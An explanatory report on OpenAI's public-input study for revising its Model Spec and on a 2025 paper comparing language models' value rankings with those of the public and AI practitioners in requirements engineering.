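OpenAI has also asked the public how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. All of them could read English, and a third were in the United States. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and the researchers compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

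Participants and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was high on fairness and objectivity and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. Participants also judged only sample answers that OpenAI had chosen.

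Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff then reviewed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

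Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale. It postponed another popular proposal, erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of these decisions.

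Public input changed a written rule, which the value surveys had not done for New York's audits or Amsterdam's model. But the change was a clarification, and OpenAI had the final say on everything else. The company didn't ask participants whether the new wording was what they had meant.

### Asking language models to rank values

Some software teams now use language models to help draft and prioritise requirements, so how the models rank values could affect those requirements. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave language models the questions that Jakesch and colleagues had asked the public and AI practitioners. They screened 23 models, used the 15 most consistent for the main tasks and analysed eight in depth, asking each question 50 times.

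The eight models included fairness in 99% of runs when prompted to pick the five most important of 12 values. Their overall top five (fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy) matched the practitioners'. Performance, which the public ranked second, was not among them. Correlations between the models' rankings and the practitioners' ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Correlations with the public's rankings were lower, from 0.37 to 0.53, and not statistically significant.

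Yamani and colleagues then had the eight models rank concrete requirements for four systems, including one that monitors diabetes and one that predicts credit card defaults. Fairness dropped in priority, while performance ranked first or second for every system except the credit card one. The researchers also write that the models consistently ranked fairness above performance in this task, which seems inconsistent with those results.

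The paper reports that 78% of the requirement rankings were within two places of the importance the models had earlier given the same values, and 17.7% matched exactly. Random rankings of six values would be within two places 67% of the time and match exactly 17% of the time. The models' stated values therefore predicted their priorities only slightly better than chance.

The wording of the requirements may explain part of the mismatch. One of the eight models, o1-mini, wrote the first drafts, which the researchers edited. Even someone who cares about fairness could give a badly worded fairness requirement a low rank. The eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

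Yamani and colleagues recommend that engineers use models only as assistants and review their output. A team should be particularly careful about asking a model which values matter to users, because these models' answers resembled those of AI practitioners. The team might mistake its own priorities for the public's.
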